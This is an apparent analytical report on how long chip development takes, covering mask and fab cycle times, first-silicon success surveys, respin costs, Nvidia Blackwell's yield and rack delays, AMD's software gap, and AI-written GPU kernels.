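Mask correction is the step that depends most directly on computing power. AI could also help with mask inspection, where engineers must determine which of the many detected defects would affect the printed chip. If correction and defect review took three weeks each and software halved both, the company would get its chips three weeks sooner, cutting the time from tapeout to package by about 8 percent.

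Physics and machine speed set a minimum time for most other steps. An electron beam has to deliver a certain dose to the mask, and a scanner has to deliver enough light to the resist. Atomic layer deposition is slow because it builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Engineers can speed up these steps with brighter light sources, faster machines or new materials, but a foundry then has to buy and install them.

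Waiting between machines offers the most time to save, and scheduling software can reduce it. TSMC uses GPUs to compute its schedules, and Nvidia reports "notable improvements in fab productivity" without giving a number. But a foundry can use a better schedule either to finish wafers faster or to run its machines closer to full use and make more wafers with the same wait. TSMC has good reason to choose more wafers, because large customers book its capacity two to three years ahead.

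Rapidus is trying to cut the wait by processing wafers one at a time at every step, including steps that other foundries run in batches. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports targets of 50 days for ordinary wafers and 15 for hot lots. Cutting the usual 120 days to 50 would save ten weeks, far more than faster mask software could. If 15 days is achievable, most of the 120 days comes from waiting and batching rather than from the physical limits of processing.

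But some machines handle fewer wafers this way, which makes production more expensive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* (2026) reports that Rapidus has finished building its factory and begun testing, but the company doesn't plan mass production until 2027. Nobody will know until then whether it can keep to 50 days with a full line.

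## First-silicon failures and the cost of respins

A project achieves first-silicon success if the first version of its chip goes into production without a respin. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from Siemens EDA, which sells chip design and verification software and has surveyed engineers about their projects since 2007. Wilson Research Group, a survey firm, collects the answers. The share of respondents reporting first-silicon success has fallen sharply, to 5 percent in 2026.

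### The survey record

From 2010 to 2020, the first-silicon success rate stayed between 30 and 33 percent, except in 2018, when it was 26 percent, according to Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. It has fallen in every survey since. These figures leave out FPGA projects, which don't need masks.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule | Source of participants |
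|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Most | Sample provider |

The 2020 figures come from Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020), and the 2022 figures come from Siemens' *Part 12* (2023). Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, designs the survey and writes most of the reports on it.

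Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, 284 working on FPGAs and 320 on other chips. Five percent of 320 is only 16 people. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 14.4 to 5 percent.

In Foster's announcement, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the "overwhelming majority" of respondents reported needing several versions, but the other 95 percent aren't broken down by how many they needed. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys gave a rough figure for 2024 when he discussed that year's survey in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, saying that 50 percent "do a second round." He also said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

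### What causes respins

Logic and functional errors, in which the circuit does the wrong thing, have long been the leading cause of respins. Some are design mistakes, while others arise because the specification was wrong or incomplete, or changed during the project.

Analog circuits are another large source of respins. Foster reported that 41 percent of respondents' respins in 2020 involved problems with tuning analog circuits, compared with 11 percent for safety features and 10 percent for security features. A respin can have several causes, so the percentages for all causes add up to more than 100. The analog figure was high again in 2022, although Foster had suspected that the 2020 result was a fluke. Only about 16 percent of the cases involved nodes of 7 nanometers or below, so the problem wasn't confined to advanced chips.

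Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that by 2024 the share of respins involving logic errors was steady or falling, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were becoming more common. In 2026, respondents also reported problems with firmware, power, clocking and timing.

Automation that improves RTL testing mainly helps catch logic errors. RTL testing can't show that an analog circuit will behave differently on silicon than in simulation, or that too few chips on each wafer will work. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, for example, needed a mask change in 2024 to improve its yield.

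### How far to trust the decline

Until 2022 the participants came from industry lists, including the membership of the Verification Academy, a training site that Siemens runs. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that since 2024 they have come from a sample provider (a company that finds people for surveys) and have had to answer screening questions. But Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 sample still came from industry lists.

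Siemens warns against comparing exact values from before and after the change in recruitment method, so part of the fall from 24 to 14.4 percent may reflect different participants. But the rate also fell by 8 points between 2020 and 2022 and by more than 9 points between 2024 and 2026, and the recruitment method stayed the same within both periods. The decline is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

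The 2026 sample also had an especially large number of people working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators. If those chips need more respins than others, the average could have fallen without any type of chip doing worse. In that case, 5 percent would be a poor estimate for the whole industry but perhaps a better one for AI accelerators.

Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports that a Siemens executive called the 2024 figure "astonishing and shocking" while presenting the company's AI verification tools. But Siemens kept its account team's customers out of the 2020 and 2024 samples and has not changed the wording of the recurring questions, so its interest in selling tools gives more reason to doubt its explanations than its numbers.

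A bigger problem is that the survey counts a planned second version as a failure. Wong and colleagues say that most design teams budget time for several steppings. Semiconductor Engineering reports that large companies designing chips for their own use often budget for a respin. A team in a hurry may tape out a chip it knows is imperfect, because tests run much faster on real silicon than in simulation. If OpenAI puts Jalapeño's B0 version into production, the chip will count as a first-silicon failure, even though the A0 samples ran language models. Some of the decline may therefore come from changes in companies' plans rather than from more mistakes.

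Foster says the study does not establish that AI acceleration, embedded processors, security or any other single factor lowers first-silicon success. His interpretation, in Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, is that more of the risk now comes from interactions between hardware, firmware, power management and workloads. The finished product can fail even if every block passes its tests and the software starts up on an emulator. He also thinks inexperience contributes. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, he writes that the decline is especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design them, including large cloud providers.

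Brian Bailey argued in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* that there are too few leading-edge designs to explain the 2024 result. He blamed the pressure on teams throughout the industry to deliver more in the same time with the same tools, and suggested that cost cutting might also have contributed. The survey can't show which of these explanations is right.

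### Metal-only and full respins

When engineers find a fault during bring-up, they first look for a way around it in firmware. If there isn't one, the cheapest repair is a metal-only respin, which changes the wiring and leaves the transistors beneath it alone. It works as follows:

1. Engineers design a fix that uses spare cells, which are unused logic gates that the team scattered across the original layout for this purpose.
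2. They try the fix on an existing chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut tiny wires and add new ones.
3. They update the layout, check it, and order masks only for the wiring layers that changed.
4. The foundry finishes wafers that it had set aside with their transistors complete but no wiring.

The new version usually keeps its letter and gets a new number, so A0 becomes A1.

If fixing a fault takes more new logic than the spare cells can provide, or a change to the transistors themselves, the team needs a full respin, which takes the chip from version A0 to B0. Designers correct the RTL, verification engineers bring coverage back up to target, and the physical design team revises the layout and repeats the final checks. The company usually has to buy a complete mask set, and the foundry starts again with blank wafers.

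The table gives estimated times for each type at ordinary priority, assuming a chip with 80 mask layers, half of them for wiring, and a factory that needs 1.5 days per layer. The times for designing the fix and making a few masks are rough guesses.

| Step | Metal-only respin | Full respin |
|---|---|---|
| Design and check the fix | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Make the masks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Process the wafers | 9 weeks | 17 weeks |
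| Test and package the chips | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Total | 25 weeks, or about 6 months | 43 weeks, or about 10 months |

Paying for priority would shorten both full and metal-only respins. Jalapeño probably took about 26 weeks from tapeout to first samples, versus 37 weeks for the same steps in the table, so a full respin at that pace would take about 32 weeks. The metal-only estimate depends on the foundry having set wafers aside; otherwise, the wafers take 17 weeks instead of 9.

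The price of a mask set has risen from hundreds of thousands of dollars at 90 to 45 nanometers to more than $1 million at 28, more than $10 million at 7 and approaching $40 million at 3, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. At $40 million for 80 masks, the average mask costs $500,000, so a metal-only respin that changes six masks would cost about $3 million. The real price could be well above that, because the lowest wiring layers have very fine features that need some of the most expensive masks. An engineer commenting on SemiAnalysis's newsletter wrote that a respin at an advanced node costs nearly as much as a new mask set if it changes the transistor layers and most of the lower wiring.

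The same engineer said that on every team he had worked with, "respin" meant a change to the transistor layers. Survey participants who use the word that way may not have counted metal-only revisions. If so, the true rate of first-silicon success is even lower than reported.

For an AI accelerator, the delay from a respin usually costs much more than the new masks. Wong and colleagues say that even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars. If a company releases a chip every year, a ten-month respin takes up most of the time before the next chip is due.

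### The expected delay

If 95 percent of projects need at least one respin, the average delay is at least 0.95 × 6 months = 5.7 months when every respin is metal-only, and 0.95 × 10 months = 9.5 months when every respin is full. Some projects need several respins, which raises the average further.

Assuming that every version of a chip has the same chance of success, p, overestimates the number of respins when p is low. The average number of versions would be 1/p, which is a believable 3.3 when p is 30 percent. But when p is 5 percent, it is 20 versions, or 19 respins, and at ten months each the average chip would be almost 16 years late. Real projects need far fewer. Even Intel's long-delayed Sapphire Rapids processor, which Wong and colleagues use as an example of a high stepping number, only reached E5.

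It is wrong to assume that every version has the same chance of working, because a second version is much more likely to work than a first. By then, engineers can test real chips, which run far faster than an emulator, and they leave most of the design unchanged. If the team always meant to ship the second version, the first version's "failure" is also weak evidence about whether the second will work.

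Schirrmeister's remark allows a rough estimate of how often second versions succeed. In 2024, 14 percent of projects succeeded with their first version. If he meant that another 50 percent of all projects succeeded with their second, then the second version worked for 50 of the remaining 86 percent, or about 58 percent of the projects that needed one.

Let q be the chance that each later version succeeds. A share 1 − p of projects needs at least one respin, and those projects need 1/q respins on average, so

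expected respins = (1 − p) / q

With q rounded to 60 percent, the results are:

| First-silicon success (p) | Expected respins | Delay if all are metal-only | Delay if all are full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 14.4% | 1.4 | 9 months | 14 months |
| 5% | 1.6 | 10 months | 16 months |

The fall in first-silicon success from 30 to 5 percent therefore adds only about 0.4 respins per project, or two and a half to four months. The fall looks dramatic partly because the survey's headline figure doesn't distinguish a project that needed one quick wiring fix from one that needed four full respins.

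A respin can delay a product by less time than the respin takes, because software engineers can keep working on the faulty chips while the factory makes new ones. If the software needs another five months anyway, a ten-month respin delays the product by five months. Wang's formula for expected delivery time counts only this additional delay.

### Whether automated design will mean fewer respins

If better verification raised first-silicon success from 5 to 50 percent, expected respins would fall from about 1.6 to 0.8. That would save 4.5 to 7.5 months, mostly of manufacturing time, before allowing for overlap with software. Cutting a 20-month design stage by two thirds would save about 13 months. Avoiding respins would therefore save a third to a half as much time as this very large speedup in design, and a company could do both. The gain from avoiding respins would be smaller if many companies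 still chose to make a second version for better performance.

Faster design could also let more errors through. Only 5 percent of projects succeed on first silicon, so extra errors would cause delay mostly by making later versions fail too. If q, the chance that a respin works, fell from 60 to 50 percent, projects would need 0.3 more respins on average. That would add two to three months, cancelling out a cut of about ten weeks in design time.

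Companies were already under this strain before AI agents did much of the work. Matt Graham of Cadence, another design software company, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2025 that some customers had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that none were hiring enough people to match. AI could make up for the missing engineers or encourage companies to start even more projects than they can check properly.

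The survey shows no sign so far that AI has reduced respins. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that in 2026, 82.8 percent of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent said it was broadly integrated across their work. First-silicon success fell in the same survey. But a chip ready for production by 2026 probably first taped out in 2024 or 2025, when AI models were much weaker, so the survey is a late and indirect measure of what current models can do.

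AI-written chip designs can pass their tests and still be wrong. *ChipArc* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that write and repair RTL, and reports a check of 448 designs for CVDP, a public set of chip design tasks. At least 31 of the designs, or 7 percent, were wrong although they had passed the official tests. One was a network receiver that flagged every valid packet as an error. Another, a stopwatch, had passed by luck and failed on 21 of 40 different sets of random inputs.

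The tests were partly at fault. When the researchers introduced bugs that changed a design's behavior, the CVDP tests caught only 74 percent of them, and six of the test programs could never report a failure. A chip company's tests should be much more thorough, but even rare errors add up across the many blocks of a large chip. If a chip has 100 new blocks and each has a 1 percent chance of hiding a serious error, the chance that all 100 are sound is only 37 percent.

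AI agents can also do kinds of checking that engineers seldom have time for. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how agents wrote a small chip design, the software to run on it, and machine-checked proofs about parts of the system in seven days. The team sent the design to Tiny Tapeout, a program that puts many people's small designs on one shared chip. The design, which the paper calls modest, is far simpler than an accelerator. But writing proofs has traditionally taken experts a great deal of time, so agents that write them quickly could make formal verification practical for many more blocks. Clarke reports that projects in the 2024 survey that used formal and other advanced verification methods had fewer respins, though the teams that use these methods may also be more skilled in other ways.

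The best evidence would come from following similar projects with and without AI agents through to production. Wang proposes such a study. Every team would have to meet the same standard before its design was accepted, and the researchers would count the defects that went undetected and the respins that followed. They would also record separately how long each project took to reach the factory, how long manufacturing took, and how long the finished chips took to pass their tests. No chip company has published such a comparison.

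## Testing the first chips and building them into systems

Engineers can't run a design at full speed, with real software and real heat, until the first chips arrive. Testing those chips (bring-up) and building them into systems can each take up to a year, with some overlap. Better design tools could prevent some of the faults that take up this time, but others depend on things no design file describes, such as whether a coolant coupling leaks.

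### From power-on to production

Bring-up starts on a tester, a machine that feeds the chip thousands of input patterns and checks the outputs. Software generates the patterns during design, so this step is quick if the chip works. Engineers then mount the chip on a large board that gives them access to its connections, power it on, check the clocks and load the firmware. According to Wong and colleagues, the first chip sometimes doesn't start, and the engineers have to find out why before they can test anything else.

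Debugging a chip is harder than debugging its RTL because engineers can't see most of the signals inside the chip. They can read part of its state through a debug port and measure the signals at its pins with an oscilloscope. To see more, they try to reproduce the fault on an emulator. But a fault that appears once an hour on a 1 GHz chip appears once in 3.6 trillion clock cycles, which would take six weeks on an emulator that runs a million cycles a second. Engineers therefore look for a shorter sequence of events that triggers the same fault. AI agents could help a lot, since they can write diagnostic programs and search logs around the clock.

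Once engineers understand a fault, they try to avoid it in firmware. The firmware might turn off a power-saving mode that corrupts data, for example, or make one block wait a few cycles for another. A workaround like this can take days, while a respin takes months, but it often reduces performance somewhat.

Engineers also have to show that the chips will last. In a high-temperature operating life test, they run chips hotter than normal so that weak ones fail early. Wong and colleagues say this takes three to seven days on average, and up to six weeks (1,000 hours) for uses such as cars and aircraft. Engineers also test whether the packages withstand humidity and repeated heating and cooling.

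The usual formula for how much heat speeds up aging is

A = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where A is the speedup, E is the activation energy of the process that wears out the chip, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a common textbook value for E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 80°C ages about 13 times as fast at 125°C. A test of 168 hours then stands for about three months of use, and one of 1,000 hours for about a year and a half. Engineers can't save much time by raising the temperature further, because extreme heat causes failures that would never happen in normal use. Cheap design labor doesn't shorten these tests either, although they can run while other engineers are still debugging.

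Chips from the same wafer differ slightly, so engineers run each one at progressively higher clock speeds, and the company can sell the fastest as premium parts. This is called speed binning. Engineers also switch off defective sections, and Wong and colleagues say Nvidia's GPUs almost never have all their processing units enabled.

Next, engineers put working chips on boards with storage and networking, and test them with drivers, an operating system and ordinary applications. Partners get early samples so they can try their own software and report problems.

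As production ramps up, faults appear that were too rare to show up in the samples. If one packaged chip in 1,000 has a certain defect, a team that tests 100 samples has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A company that makes a million chips a quarter will make about 1,000 with that defect. Engineers examine the chips that fail and adjust the manufacturing process or the final tests.

### Blackwell's low yield

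Nvidia had problems at several of these stages in 2024 with Blackwell, a GPU made of two large dies that work as one. Chief executive Jensen Huang said on the company's May earnings call that Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, according to Quartz. Nvidia's second fiscal quarter ended on July 28, and by then it had shipped only samples.

The Information reported a design flaw in early August, according to Fortune (2024). Later that month, CRN's *Nvidia* cited other reports that put the delay at three months or more.

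On August 28, Nvidia disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2024) that it had changed the Blackwell GPU's mask "to improve production yield" and had made financial provisions for "low-yielding Blackwell material". It planned to start ramping up production in its fourth fiscal quarter, from late October 2024 to late January 2025. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* (2024) reports a $908 million writedown, mainly for failed Blackwell parts. Huang told analysts that the mask change was complete and that the GPU had needed no functional changes. In October, according to Reuters, he said that a design flaw had lowered the yield and that it was entirely Nvidia's fault.

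The most detailed explanation from outside the company, *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), traced the shortage mainly to the package. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use CoWoS-L, a newer version of TSMC's advanced packaging. The older version, CoWoS-S, rests the dies on one large slab of silicon, which is brittle and hard to make much bigger. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges embedded in an organic base. In Blackwell, the bridges between the two GPU dies carry 10 terabytes of data a second, so TSMC has to place them very accurately.

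Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree of warming, and a typical organic substrate by about 15. If a package cools by 200 degrees after soldering, a 50-millimeter piece of silicon would shrink by 0.03 millimeters on its own, and the substrate beneath it by 0.15. Because the two are bonded together, the package bends instead. The 0.12-millimeter difference is several times the spacing of the finest connections in such a package, so bending can break some of them.

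Patel and colleagues also reported rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, the GPU's top few wiring layers, and the bumps that connect the GPU to the package. 3D InCites reported that Nvidia would have to requalify the revised design with TSMC before mass production.

The rumors fit Nvidia's statements well. Changing a GPU's wiring layers requires new masks and can make the chip easier to package without changing what it computes. The accounts of the warping and the mask change may therefore describe the same problem, but Nvidia did not mention the package in its August filing.

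The reported delay is also about as long as a metal-only respin would take. The earlier estimate of 25 weeks included nine weeks for processing 40 wiring layers. If Nvidia changed only the last ten layers, processing would take about two weeks and the whole respin would take 18 weeks, or about four months. Priority lots could bring that closer to three months.

Patel and colleagues were well informed but not always right. They expected Nvidia to cancel its eight-GPU B100 and B200 servers, apart from small early volumes, but Nvidia later sold B200 servers widely.

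The length of the delay also depends on which earlier plan it is measured against. Nvidia had said shipments would begin in the second half of 2024, and Fortune noted that the new date still barely fell within that period. Compared with Huang's statement in May, the start slipped by about two quarters, but he may have meant early shipments rather than the ramp.

Nvidia reported about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, when volume sales came. In August 2024 it had forecast "several billion".

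### Trouble in the 72-GPU racks

Nvidia sells Blackwell both in ordinary servers and in the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack in which 72 GPUs exchange data almost as if they were one machine. The rack draws about 125 kilowatts, according to Patel and colleagues, compared with 12 to 20 for most data center racks. Removing all that heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would take about three liters a second per rack.

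In August 2024 Patel and colleagues listed problems with power delivery, overheating, complicated circuit boards and leaking coolant hose couplings. They considered most of these minor and blamed the package for the shortage. According to a post on SemiWiki's forum, a weak source, Nvidia repeatedly reassessed the rack design.

Suppliers had expected to ship the 72-GPU racks in early November 2024, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*. The date slipped to January, and the suppliers then moved it up to the first week of December. On that schedule, a chip delay of three months or more delayed the first racks by only one month.

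Problems continued after the first racks. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that overheating, leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips had held up shipments, and that suppliers had fixed the problems earlier that year. Rack faults that looked minor in August had become a main cause of delay once the GPUs were available. The shortage of GPUs had probably hidden these faults until then, because a supplier with few GPUs can't build and test many complete racks.

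A large rack also makes small failure rates matter more. If each GPU and its connections had a 1 percent chance of failing in the first month, the chance that all 72 kept working would be only 48 percent. Patel and colleagues say that Nvidia recommends keeping at least one compute tray per rack in reserve for this reason. Each tray holds four GPUs, about 6 percent of the rack's total.

### What engineers could have found before tapeout

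No one outside Nvidia has seen its records of these faults, so the table's entries are rough judgments. The delays overlap, so their sum would overstate the total delay.

| Fault | What software could have caught | What needed hardware | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low GPU yield and package warping | Some of the bending, given good data on the materials | Real yield, and how the materials behave in production | 3–4 months |
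| Overheating in the rack | Most of it, by simulating heat and coolant flow | Blocked channels and uneven assembly | About 3 months for all the rack faults |
| Coolant leaks | Very little | Couplings from each supplier, connected and disconnected many times | Included above |
| Faulty connections between chips | Poor signal quality in the planned wiring | Damaged or badly seated connectors | Included above |

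The rack estimate assumes that suppliers had solved most of the problems by about March 2025, three months after the first racks were due.

Engineers already use software to predict how a package will bend. The prediction depends on the stiffness and thermal expansion of each material, and on the temperatures at which the plant bonds them. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, so Nvidia and TSMC had little production data to check their models against. An AI agent could have run more simulations, but they would have used the same uncertain inputs.

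Some physical tests don't need the finished chip, though. A packaging plant can build trial packages from blank silicon of the right size, heat them and measure how far they bend. A company could do this a year before tapeout, while it can still change the wiring cheaply. Engineers can also test pumps, hoses and couplings with electric heaters in place of GPUs. If AI makes design work cheaper, companies could spend some of the savings on such tests, which might save more time than designing the chip faster would.

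Of these problems, software bugs in the racks cause the delays that AI can most easily shorten, because engineers can fix them without new parts. A leaking coupling takes longer to fix because the supplier has to find the cause, change the part, make thousands of new ones and send people to replace those already installed.

A few months mattered a great deal to customers. 3D InCites reported that Google had ordered more than 400,000 GB200 chips for over $10 billion and Microsoft had planned to have GB200s ready for OpenAI by the first quarter of 2025.

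### Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin

Blackwell Ultra, which Nvidia sells in racks as the GB300, has more memory and higher performance than the first Blackwell. For the GB200, Nvidia supplied whole boards with the GPUs, CPU, memory and power circuits. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2024 that Nvidia planned to supply less of the GB300's board, which would have given other companies more to design and qualify.

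The GB300 arrived without a comparable public delay. In August 2025 Nvidia said the transition had been seamless because the racks shared the GB200's architecture, software and physical footprint. In the quarter ending that October, the GB300 made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. But the GB300's GPU, Blackwell Ultra, also kept most of the earlier GPU design and the same type of package, so the unchanged rack doesn't fully explain the easier transition.

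Vera Rubin is a better test. It has a new GPU, a new CPU and a newer type of HBM, but it goes into the same basic rack, which Nvidia calls Oberon. Nvidia redesigned the trays inside, partly to remove cables and make assembly faster. In June 2026, server suppliers expected shipments to pick up from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*).

The suppliers were right. On November 17, Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, in line with its plan for the second half of 2026. The platform earned $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) calls this the fastest product ramp in the company's history. It is the fastest in dollars, but not as a share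 of revenue. Vera Rubin's $20 billion was about 17 percent of the quarter's revenue, while Blackwell's $11 billion had been about 28 percent.

Kerravala also reports that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time needed for Grace Blackwell, the platform behind the GB200. This is the most direct evidence that keeping the rack helped, but the difference was only about one month in a project that takes years. The cloud companies also benefited from having already installed liquid cooling and from having technicians who knew how to run such racks.

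In late November 2026, the bank Nomura cut its estimate of Nvidia's Rubin units for the year by about 380,000, or 19 percent, to 1.63 million and moved deliveries into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*. Nomura blamed production constraints, so the cut is not evidence that bring-up or rack testing went wrong again.

Kyber, the new rack that Nvidia planned for its 2027 chip, Rubin Ultra, is the clearest contrast. It holds 144 of Nvidia's most advanced chips in one enclosure. In July 2026, three months after Huang showed the rack on stage, SemiAnalysis said it had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026).

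Nvidia's Kyber rack was reportedly delayed because of its midplane, a large circuit board that the trays plug into from both sides. Nvidia also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026).

Tu (2026) reported in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* that Nvidia denied Kyber was late, and that its Taiwanese suppliers expected the reported delay to have little effect on its chip plans. A week later, Huang said the company's roadmap was intact but did not address the reported delay, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

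If SemiAnalysis is right, a new rack can delay a system by a year even when the chip is on time. Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra in the Oberon rack in 2027, but customers who want 144 chips in one enclosure would have to wait until 2028.

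## Software for a new accelerator

A new accelerator cannot run AI models until engineers have written several layers of software for it, even if the hardware passes every test.

| Layer | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and firmware | Start the chip and give it memory and work | Nvidia's GPU driver |
| Compiler | Translates programs into the chip's instructions | XLA, for Google's TPUs |
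| Kernels | Do the core arithmetic, such as multiplying matrices | FlashAttention |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | Nvidia's NCCL, AMD's MoRI |
| Framework support | Lets researchers' existing code run on the chip | PyTorch |
| Serving software | Groups users' requests and assigns them to chips | vLLM, SGLang |

Nvidia first released CUDA, its platform for programming its GPUs, in 2007. Developers have written and tested most AI software on CUDA first, so a rival chipmaker has to rebuild the same software layers or find customers who will. This task contributed to the failure of several AI chip startups. People in the industry call Nvidia's advantage the CUDA moat. AMD's equivalent platform is ROCm.

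### Why a fast chip can run slowly

A chip's peak speed is how much arithmetic it could do each second if all its arithmetic units worked on every clock cycle, but the units often have to wait for data. According to Shan and colleagues, the B0 version of Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and its memory supplies 15.4 terabytes a second. To reach its peak speed, the chip has to do about 870 operations for every byte it fetches from memory.

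When a language model writes text for one user, it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so the chip does only four operations per byte, or 0.5 percent of its peak. If it serves 100 users together, it can use each weight 100 times per fetch, which raises the limit to 46 percent. (This ignores all other memory traffic, so the real limit is lower.)

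How close the chip gets to its limit depends largely on the kernels. In attention, the step where a model relates each token to the others, a simple kernel writes a large table of intermediate results to memory and reads it back. FlashAttention processes the table in pieces small enough to stay on the chip, which made attention two to four times faster, according to *AutoKernel* (2026). FlashAttention's second version reached 50 to 73 percent of peak speed on Nvidia's A100, and its third reached 85 percent on the H100.

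These kernels don't carry over well to new chips. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that each GPU generation has needed a new version of FlashAttention, which took experts months to develop and was typically 1.5 to 2 times faster than the last. On the new GPU, the old kernel would reach only half to two-thirds of the available speed.

Old chips can also lack kernels for new models. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs run Kimi K3 poorly because nobody has written tuned kernels for that combination, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

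### AMD's software since 2024

AMD's MI300X had a higher peak speed than Nvidia's H100, at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second against 989 trillion. But when SemiAnalysis tested both on matrix multiplication in late 2024, the MI300X delivered about 620 trillion, or 47 percent of its peak, and the H100 delivered about 720 trillion, or 73 percent.

Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that SemiAnalysis had earlier given AMD no chance of catching up. They also report that Microsoft stopped buying AMD's accelerators after the MI300X because of poor software and unreliable memory chips. By July 2026 they thought AMD had a great chance, provided it fixed the problems with its new rack and resolved its shortage of test machines.

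AMD's current results depend on the benchmark. In the April 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, its MI355X chip roughly matched Nvidia's B200 on Llama 2 70B and reached 92 to 104 percent of the newer B300's speed, according to StorageReview. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and AMD submitted nothing for the harder DeepSeek-R1 test in that round, as The Decoder noted. AMD did submit DeepSeek-R1 results in September, according to its *Posts tagged MLPerf*.

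SemiAnalysis runs a more demanding public benchmark, InferenceX. In August 2026 it added AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents, with long prompts and many turns. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report very uneven results for the MI355X:

| Model | MI355X compared with Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Close to the B200 at low throughput, behind at high throughput |
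| Kimi K3 | Better value than the GB300 over part of the range, using AMD's own serving engine |
| GLM 5.3 | Up to 5 times worse value at high speed with open-source SGLang, but ahead of the GB300 in places with AMD's engine |
| Qwen3.5 397B | More than 20 times behind at one speed, using SGLang |
| MiniMax M3 | Far behind, especially on long sessions |

The AMD chip is the same in every row, so most of this variation must come from software. AMD's own engine often does best, but most AI labs won't use it in production because it lacks features they need.

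Success on one workload may not carry over to another. In July, Shan, Nishball and Xie reported that AMD had caught up with the B200 on MiniMax M3. AMD's engineers had tuned their software for short, single-turn requests, and it performed badly on AgentX's long sessions. One cause was a missing function for copying many blocks of data between GPU and CPU memory at once. Without it, the GPU couldn't make good use of the server's main memory. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* points out that no specification sheet would reveal this problem.

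Such faults can disappear quickly. In under 30 days, software fixes made Kimi K2.5 respond up to 18 times faster on AMD's chips. But Nvidia's software also improves. In one comparison, AMD's MI355X matched the performance per dollar of Nvidia's B200 on DeepSeek V4 Pro until August 21, when new optimizations put the B200 ahead.

### Kernels written by AI models

AI agents are well suited to writing kernels because they can run each attempt and immediately see whether it is correct and how fast it is. One of the best results comes from *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which gave a general coding agent one short prompt to measure an existing kernel on a B200 and write one at least 1.2 times as fast without looking at the original code. Using Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the agent wrote kernels that were on average 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast as human-maintained open-source libraries on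 8 of 10 types of calculation.

It did worst on the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, where it reached 0.77 times the speed of the human version, which experts have optimized heavily. A specialized Nvidia agent, *AVO* (2026), reached 1.18 times the human version's speed in the same comparison.

The models are improving fast. On 12 test cases, kernels produced with Opus 4.8, a model available by May 2026, averaged 0.51 times the speed of the reference kernels. With the same simple setup, the average rose to 0.67 with Opus 5 and 1.18 with Fable 5.1.

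Each of those kernels had to handle only one input size. When a single run had to cover every size in a standard list, Fable 5.1's average fell to 0.71. Specialized tools and instructions raised that to 0.97, though they gave no overall benefit on single sizes.

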